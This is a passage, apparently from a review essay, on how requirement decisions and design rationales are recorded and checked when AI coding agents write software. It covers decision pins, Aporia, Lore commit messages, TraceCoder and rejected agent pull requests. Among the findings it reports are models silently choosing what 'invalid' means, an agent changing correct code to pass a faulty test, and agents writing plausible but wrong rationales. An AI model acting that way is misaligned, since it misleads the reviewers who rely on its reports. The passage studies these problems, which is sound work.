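Taking more samples makes an alternative reading more likely to appear, provided the model ever produces it, but the cost rises quickly. If each sample has probability *q* of giving that reading, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*k*. For a reading that appears 5 percent of the time, the chance of missing it is about 60 percent with ten samples and 28 percent with 25. A 95 percent chance of seeing a reading that appears 1 percent of the time requires about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks at over 391 dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 13 dollars for ten samples.

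They also simulated ClarifyGPT's method, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the programs and another model playing the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent on the original wording. On 23 percent of the tasks, the samples all agreed on a wrong program, so the system never asked a question. On the others, it could ask only about differences between the samples. If two programs shared an error and differed only in how they treated an empty list, it would ask the user about empty lists and not about the error.

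(The share of tasks with agreement on a wrong program rose to 37 percent after one question. This doesn't mean that the questions did harm, because the share of correct programs rose as well. The answers made the samples more alike, including many that were still wrong.)

Models can also ask questions without comparing programs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs and told them to ask a simulated client about missing details before writing any code. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5 percent on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test on 67 of the tasks. Because the models were told to ask, the scores don't show how often they would do so unprompted. The 33 failures may include ordinary coding mistakes.

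### When repeated attempts do disagree

Sampling reveals some of the points that requirements leave open. Yang and colleagues generated five programs for each requirement and compared them in pairs. In one part of their benchmark, 14 percent of GPT-4's pairs gave different test results when the requirements were clear, and 28 percent did when they were ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis also found more disagreement on average on the altered tasks, but the average can rise even if the samples for many individual tasks remain identical.

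A study of medical-device requirements is more encouraging. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logical formulas five times. They then used a solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, to look for values where two translations of a requirement gave different results. It found them for 12 requirements. Two of these limit the air allowed in the blood line to 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed on which limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

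Mitsui treats this as the most serious challenge to the case for pins, because disagreement that stays hidden in programs might show up in logic. But the two results are compatible, since the translations of the other 52 requirements agreed and nobody independently checked how many of those were ambiguous. The solver also has an advantage unrelated to sampling, which is that it checks every possible flow. Someone comparing two programs on a list of test inputs would miss the difference at 200 if 200 weren't on the list.

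Some of Hall and Eiers's figures are also inconsistent. They report that only 44 percent of pairs of translations agreed. But if all five translations agreed for 52 of the 64 requirements, at least 81 percent of pairs of translations of the same requirement must have agreed. Their table also lists 14 different translations for a requirement that the model supposedly translated five times.

When it finds a disagreement, their system has the model rewrite the requirement until the translations match, then shows the user the result. All 12 ended in agreement, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the rewrite kept the original meaning. One original requirement has a pump deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume", while the rewritten version has only the rate. A reviewer who sees just the final wording could easily miss that the model removed an option.

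### Building the disagreement on purpose

Mitsui's method doesn't wait for samples to differ. It has a model write two programs that disagree about a particular point:

1. The model lists the points that the requirement leaves open, such as how to treat a negative radius.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that differ on it and proposes an input.
3. The system runs both programs on the input and keeps it only if the results differ. A radius of 3.5 fails this check, and a radius of −2 passes.
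4. A person looks at the two results, an error and −33.51, and picks one.
5. The system stores the open point, the input and the chosen result. Mitsui calls this record a decision pin.

The pin for the sphere function consists of "treatment of a negative radius", the input −2 and the result "raises an error". The system can include the pin in the request when a model writes the real program, then run that program on −2 to check that it raises an error.

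Teams already write example inputs and results before they start programming. They usually choose examples that seem typical or important, but these may not settle an open question. The volume for a radius of 3.5 is a good example, yet it fits both readings. Running the two throwaway programs on an example shows whether it distinguishes between the readings.

Mitsui tried the method with two models on the 40 tasks, with these results:

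| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some input separated the two reference programs | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| The system kept that input, and it still separated them when all errors counted as the same result | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| The input separated them on the intended point | 34 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The method found a separating input for 92.5 percent of the tasks and produced a valid pin for 85 or 90 percent. The throwaway programs made a large difference for only one model, adding six tasks compared with asking for open points and inputs alone. They added one task for the other model.

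A person using the method would also see many other choices, because only 37 to 40 percent of the points that passed the check concerned the choice Mitsui had planted. A point that the model fails to list in the first step never gets a pin.

### How pins fail

A pin tests a program on a single input, which can mislead. To check this, Mitsui took 703 programs that the models had written without any instruction about the open point. He classified each program twice, first by its result on the pin's input and then by its result on a separate input from the benchmark. The two classifications agreed for 96 percent of one model's programs and 97 percent of the other's. These figures don't quite measure accuracy, because both inputs could mislead in the same way and Mitsui read only the 24 programs on which they disagreed.

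Those 24 came from three tasks. In the first, which was to extract a digit, a bug made one reference program return 16 instead of a single digit. The pin's input separated the reference programs because of that bug, not because of the open point, so the pin rejected ten correct programs. In the second, four programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed. The check counts every error as the same result, so the pin passed them as if they had rejected the input on purpose. In the third, with ten programs, the pin was right and the benchmark's input was wrong.

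Pins worked well as instructions, within limits. On the 21 tasks where a model would otherwise have gone against the recorded decision, all 210 programs written with the pin in the request gave the required result. But the request contained the answer that Mitsui then checked. When he checked a different input, pins were never worse than a general rule in words, such as "invalid input must raise an exception", but no better than a rule that spelled out which inputs it covered.

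General rules failed because they also left points open. In one experiment, Mitsui gave the models twelve rules at once, including the rule about invalid input and another that a function should preserve the type of number it receives. For a function that computes *n*(3*n* − 2), the recorded decision was that an input of 3.5 should give 29.75. Given all twelve rules, both models wrote programs that rejected 3.5 as the wrong type of number. When Mitsui removed the rules one at a time, only removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer. The models had decided what "invalid" meant without reporting it, just as they do when they decide how to handle a negative radius.

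Mitsui then asked each model five times which existing rules would conflict with the rule about number types. Neither named the rule about invalid input. Running the program on the input 3.5 revealed the conflict immediately. This is a good argument for storing decisions in a form that a computer can run, but the evidence comes from only one pair of rules. Mitsui also wanted to test whether rerunning every stored pin after each new decision would catch such conflicts, but found too few conflicts to do so.

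All these results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, published in October 2026, and the 40 tasks are small, unconnected functions. A language model drafted the tasks, and Mitsui repaired five and removed three others after seeing early results. A language model also ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. Mitsui reports all of this, and says he did not measure how much work it takes people to choose between the results or test whether a system can recognise that a new requirement raises a question somebody has already answered.

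### The missing reason

Someone who reads the sphere function later might ask why it stops with an error rather than returning −33.51. The error is the fact and −33.51 is the foil. Nobody built the steel bracket, but throwaway programs take so little effort to make that Mitsui's method can build the version that returns −33.51 and run it.

The pin stores the result the person chose but not the foil, the result the person rejected, although one extra field could hold it. Wu's system, which lists a program's implicit assumptions beside the code, includes the alternatives to each assumption. But it works after the model has written the program, and its lists are far from reliable. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means that it found every assumption and reported no false ones.

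A pin also doesn't contain a reason. Suppose a programmer wants to calculate how much metal is in a casting with round holes. She could treat each hole as a sphere with a negative radius, so that adding its volume reduces the total. She therefore needs the result −33.51, not an error. She can learn from the pin, but not from the code alone, that somebody chose the error on purpose. She still can't tell whether that person wanted to catch mistyped measurements, knew of another program that relies on the error, or picked one of the two results because the system asked for an answer. If the aim was to catch typing mistakes, she could add a separate option for holes, but if another program relies on the error, she has to look at that program first.

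The person who chose the error could have told her in a few words which it was, but the method requires only a result.

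## Reasons written down by AI agents

A programmer who wonders why the sphere function stops with an error when the radius is negative could ask a language model. The model might reply that a negative radius is probably a typing mistake. That is a sensible reason for the error, but it isn't the actual reason if somebody chose the error because another program relies on it.

Language models make it very easy to write down reasons. AI agents, which are language models that plan, write and test software over many steps, can explain other people's decisions, their own earlier decisions, or a choice they are currently making. The reliability of an explanation depends partly on what information the model had when writing it.

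### Explaining other people's decisions

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well five language models could reconstruct a rationale. They collected 100 software decisions that people had explained in public, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. They gave the models each problem and the decision, asked for the rationale, and compared the result with the arguments people had given. They used only discussions more recent than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

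They tried three methods. The first was a plain request for the rationale. The second was a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to consider the advantages, then the disadvantages, then the trade-off between them. The third divided the work among five agents: one chose up to six aspects to consider, one searched the web for background, one analysed each aspect, one reviewed the analysis, and one weighed the results.

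| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall | Misleading arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 | 3.2% |
| Chain of thought | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 | 2.3% |
| Five agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 | 1.6% |

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match one of the people's arguments. Recall is the share of the people's arguments that the model also produced. The figures are averages over the five models. The people gave about two arguments per decision.

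With the five agents, then, a typical rationale contained 1.4 arguments that people had given and 3.9 that they hadn't. The researchers judged most of the extra arguments correct and helpful, so an engineer deciding whether to keep a design could use them. But an engineer who wants to know why the team chose it would have no way to pick out the 1.4. (The true precision may be somewhat higher, since people don't write down every reason they have.)

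Misleading arguments were a small share of the total, but the plain request produced about 14 of them for every 100 decisions, and the five agents about eight. In one case, a team had decided to run parts of a program as separate processes. GPT-3.5 wrote that this would use the computer's resources more efficiently, overlooking the overhead of passing data between the processes. The chain-of-thought prompt, which includes a question about disadvantages, exposed the mistake. Only 16 percent of the rationales from the plain request discussed any weakness of the decision.

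All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. A better model would probably not make the mistake about separate processes. Missing information is harder to fix. The models' rationales typically lacked arguments from the developers' experience. For example, when one project's developers chose the Debian operating system, they considered the time they would lose in moving their code from other systems. An agent that can search the project's files may find some of this information, but only if somebody wrote it down.

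The prompts also left out the rejected alternatives, so the models were answering "why this?" and had to infer what else had been considered. Given only the mass limit and the choice of aluminium, a model could write a page on aluminium's good qualities without mentioning steel.

### Explaining its own decisions

An agent may keep no memory of a working session once it ends. A participant in a discussion group run by van Heesch and colleagues compared agents' memory to that of a one-day fly. An agent that returns to its own code a week later without a saved record has to reconstruct the reasons for its choices, as it would for anyone else's code.

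During the session, the agent can draw on its reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they act or answer. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, studied 2,801 traces from 24 coding tasks. When they told models to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best, a typical run contained about 3.5 more candidate approaches than usual. The model worked out about three of these and then dropped them. The number of code edits stayed the same, so the dropped approaches existed mainly in the trace and are lost if nobody saves it.

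Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, regard this extra reasoning as waste. It made the reasoning 2.4 to 7.4 times as long, depending on the model, and 95.2 percent of the runs succeeded, compared with 96.5 percent under the ordinary instructions. Their tasks included few decisions about a program's overall structure, where comparing approaches might help more. Success rates also don't measure the value of the dropped approaches to someone who later wants to know what the agent considered.

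Some of these alternatives may not be serious, though. A model that has to produce several approaches will do so even if only one is sensible, and the others may be the kind of pseudo-alternative that Zimmermann advises against listing. A longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more reasons, either. Telling models to think deeply made the traces 2.2 times as long, but the typical trace contained no more hypotheses, evidence or checks. Some of the reasons may come from the user. When the instructions contained a misleading hint about how the program was built, the models added assumptions that the code they had inspected didn't support.

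Even a reason that appears in the trace before a choice may not have caused the choice. Weinberger and Hozez limit their claims to the text that the models' providers make visible, not the computation behind it. Their counts therefore show which options the models wrote about, but not what determined the choice.

An engineer can test an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstances it mentions. Suppose an agent chooses aluminium for the bracket and writes that titanium, at 140 euros, is too expensive. The engineer can change the price to 15 euros, keep the rest of the request the same and rerun the agent several times, because its output varies. If the agent now chooses titanium, its choice depends on the price. The test would be less reliable on a human engineer, who would remember his first answer.

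If the agent still chooses aluminium, the result is harder to interpret. The price may have had no influence, or the agent may have had a second reason that was enough by itself, such as a preference for common materials. If it chooses another material, the choice depends on the price, but the agent might have responded the same way without writing about the price. Most maintenance work only requires knowing about the dependence, because an engineer can then tell which changes should reopen the decision.

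### Asking a person before writing the code

An agent can also ask a person to make the choice, then record the answer. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a tool that does this inside a code editor. The user enters a goal, such as limiting who can see the details of a paper submitted to a conference. Aporia then asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide the reviewers' names from the authors. With each question, it gives arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code.

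The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and Aporia writes a set of tests for each answer. Like Mitsui's decision pins, the tests check for the result the person chose. But a yes-or-no question also records the foil, so a later reader can see that the alternative to hiding the reviewers' names was showing them.

In the evaluation, 14 programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which presents its plans as ordinary text. Both tools used the same language model. Afterwards the programmers had to describe, without looking at the code, the rules their program followed, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the code.

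When participants used Aporia, 4.7 percent of the rules they described were wrong, compared with 12.1 percent when they used Claude Code. Each person described about ten or eleven rules per task, so this is roughly one mistake for every two people with Aporia and five for every four with Claude Code. One mistake was serious, because the participant believed that outsiders could see nothing when they could open the paper itself.

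Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. Several said the questions raised points they would have missed. One said that without the questions, the AI would have made its own assumptions.

The experiment was small, and it tested people's understanding of decisions they had made less than an hour earlier. It didn't test whether a newcomer could use the Decision Bank to find out why the program works as it does. A newcomer would see the question, the user's answer and the agent's arguments on both sides, but the user may have had a different reason. Users can explain their answer in a comment, but they don't have to.

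A question from Aporia about limiting each paper to three reviewers linked to existing code that already had such a limit. The participant would normally have said no, but accepted the limit because it was already there. Without a comment recording this, a later reader might think the participant considered three the right number. If somebody then removed the old limit, a reader would not know that the reason for the new one no longer applied.

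The questions also didn't always make people think. The tool recorded considered and automatic "yes" answers in the same way, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The tests that the two tools produced were supposed to help people check the result, but 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with them. They preferred to try the program by hand, and several used the Decision Bank as a checklist.

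### Attaching reasons to changes

Aporia covers the decisions people make before the agent starts, but agents make many more while they work. In *Lore*, Stetsenko (2026) proposes that agents record these decisions in the commit message for each change. Lore has a "Rejected:" line for the alternatives to a change, which developers in Al Safwan and Servant's study seldom wrote down. Other lines cover constraints, the commit author's confidence, what the commit author tested, and advice for whoever changes the code next.

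In Stetsenko's example, a program drops its users' sessions when their access expires. The agent makes the program renew access whenever the login service returns an error. The commit message lists two rejected alternatives. Extending access to 24 hours would violate the security policy, and renewing it on a timer would cause a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

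Each alternative therefore has its own reason, as steel and titanium do in the bracket example. If the security policy changes, a reader knows she can reconsider the longer access, but also that the timer still has the same fault. But all of Lore's lines are optional, so a message without a "Rejected:" line doesn't show that the agent considered only one approach.

Stetsenko argues that an agent has already worked out the reasons for a change by the time it commits the change, so a person only has to review the commit message. The message is also permanently attached to the change it describes, whereas a separate document can fall out of date as the code changes.

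A permanent record also preserves mistakes. Lore asks agents to read the "Rejected:" lines before they change a file, so that they don't explore the same dead ends again. If an agent wrongly records that a timer would cause a race condition, later agents may avoid a good solution for years. A human reader might doubt the claim and try the timer, but an agent following the procedure would rule it out. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated, which could help when a policy changes but would not reveal that an objection was wrong from the start.

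Stetsenko admits that people may approve poor records without reading them properly, and that the format does not solve the problem of trust. He proposes Lore without an experiment, but suggests one in which two teams build the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages. One of his measures is how often agents propose an approach that somebody has already rejected. A false objection would also improve that measure, because it too keeps agents from proposing the approach. The experiment would therefore also need his measures of how well and how quickly the agents complete their tasks.

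*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) relies less on what the model reports. An agent writes a program, a separate request to a language model produces tests, and the agent repairs whatever fails. Each time the agent changes a piece of code, the system stores the old version, the test that failed and the error, which it copies directly from the test run so the model can't misreport it. The system stores the model's explanation of the fault in a separate table.

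In one illustrative case, a program for Roman numerals turns 4 into IIII. A test that expects IV fails, and the agent adds IV to the program's table of numerals. A reader who asks "why this table rather than the earlier one?" gets both the foil (the old table) and the difference that mattered (the result for 4). But she doesn't learn why the agent extended the table instead of writing a special rule for 4.

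The method explains only code that somebody has had to repair. Across 30 small programming tasks, an average of 30 percent of the pieces of code were linked to a failed test, compared with 20.7 percent in an earlier run with a different model. The 30 percent is doubtful because, for seven of the tasks, the same table links a quarter of the code to a failed test but lists no repairs. Counting those seven tasks as zero would lower the average to about 24 percent.

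The system reports nothing about the rest of the program. Alssadi and colleagues take the absence of a failure to mean that the model wrote the code correctly at the first attempt, but it may also mean that no test covered that code. In either case, it doesn't explain why the model wrote the code that way. A programmer who wanted to know why a function returns an empty list would find no entry if every test had accepted the empty list.

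Some of the generated tests were also wrong. When an agent changes correct code to pass a faulty test, it may accurately record why it made the change, but that reason doesn't justify the change. The stored error message shows what the test required, so a reader can judge whether the requirement was reasonable.

### Rejections without an explanation

On GitHub, agents submit many of their changes as pull requests, which the people responsible for the project can accept or reject. A rejected pull request is an unusually complete record of a rejected alternative because it contains the finished code, but it often lacks the reason for the rejection.

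Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. They found no explicit feedback explaining the rejection in 67.9 percent of the requests. People's requests often lacked this feedback too, at 62.4 percent compared with 69.0 percent for agents' requests. The share varied far more among the agents, from 49.5 percent for Claude Code and Devin to 82.6 percent for OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

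A pull request can be rejected without explanation even when no reviewer objected to it. In one case, the author opened and closed the request on the same day without discussion. Even the stated reasons often have nothing to do with the quality of the idea. Almost a third of Devin's rejected requests had been inactive, and Devin can close such requests automatically. Another author only wanted to see how GitHub Copilot would handle a task and never meant to use the result.

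An agent that searched these requests for approaches to avoid would therefore learn very little. It could list each approach on a "Rejected:" line, but would have to leave the reason blank or guess for most of them. A plausible guess would be worse than a blank, because the next reader couldn't tell it from an objection a reviewer had actually made.

### Who checks the reasons

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 pull requests from AI agents, which contained 2,823 commit messages. It found that 70.4 percent of the messages both described the change and gave a reason for it. Earlier research cited in the paper found both in only about 56 percent of commit messages. The two figures come from different projects, but they suggest that agents give reasons at least as often as people do. It isn't clear, however, that reviewers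 give these reasons much weight.

Yet 45.6 percent of the messages with both parts belonged to pull requests that the projects accepted, compared with 58.0 percent of the other messages. Some of this difference arises because OpenAI Codex seldom gave reasons and projects accepted most of its changes. If we give both groups the same mix of agents, the gap shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 7, and almost all of the rest comes from Devin. So giving reasons probably doesn't put reviewers off, but there is no general sign that it persuades them either. Rabbi and colleagues measured only whether a message contained a reason, so the 70.4 percent may include many messages whose reasons are wrong.

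In July 2026, a group of 22 software architects and researchers met van Heesch and colleagues. Several of them named documenting decisions, especially in ADRs, as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in their work. They also valued the records as a memory that agents could consult in later sessions. But the group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions and answer for them. One participant's organisation has a document of basic rules that people and agents must follow but only people may edit.

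This division of labour works if the architect has made the decision and tells the agent why. It works less well if the agent proposes a design, the architect agrees, and the agent then writes a persuasive record of the architect's reasons. One participant worried that architects who accept a working proposal never see other possible solutions. The record could list several alternatives that the agent added for completeness, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the architect had weighed them.

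Van Heesch and colleagues use the term "fly-by approval" for agreeing to an agent's requests out of habit, as people do with cookie notices on websites. They see it as one source of cognitive debt, the gradual loss of people's understanding of a system they are responsible for. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't measure how often fly-by approval happens. The participants came from one conference that attracts people with a strong interest in design, who may be more careful than most. The Aporia user who clicked "yes" without much thought is a small piece of direct evidence for the same habit.

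A rough calculation shows why checking notes matters more than writing them. Suppose an agent writes a note instantly, and a reader who needs it saves a 20-minute search if it is correct but wastes five hours if it is wrong. If more than one note in 16 is wrong, the notes waste more of these readers' time than they save. If one in 20 is wrong, the average saving is only four minutes per reader who needs the note. Having a person correct the wrong notes would raise this to 20 minutes, so a check that takes less than 16 minutes per note saves time overall, on average, as soon as one reader needs the note.

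Checking every note would use up much of the time that the agents save. A second model could do some of the checking, such as confirming that a note matches the code or gives the bracket's correct weight. It couldn't confirm why somebody rejected an option unless that person had left some evidence.

The architects' answer was to match the amount of checking to what they called criticality, a combination of how uncertain a decision is and how much it would cost to change. Suppose an agent records that the team rejected a plastic spacer because of its price, when in fact the spacer had cracked in the cold. If plastic later became cheaper, somebody could rely on that note and put the spacer into thousands of machines. The engineer who tested the spacer could correct the note in a minute, but only if somebody asks him while he still works there.
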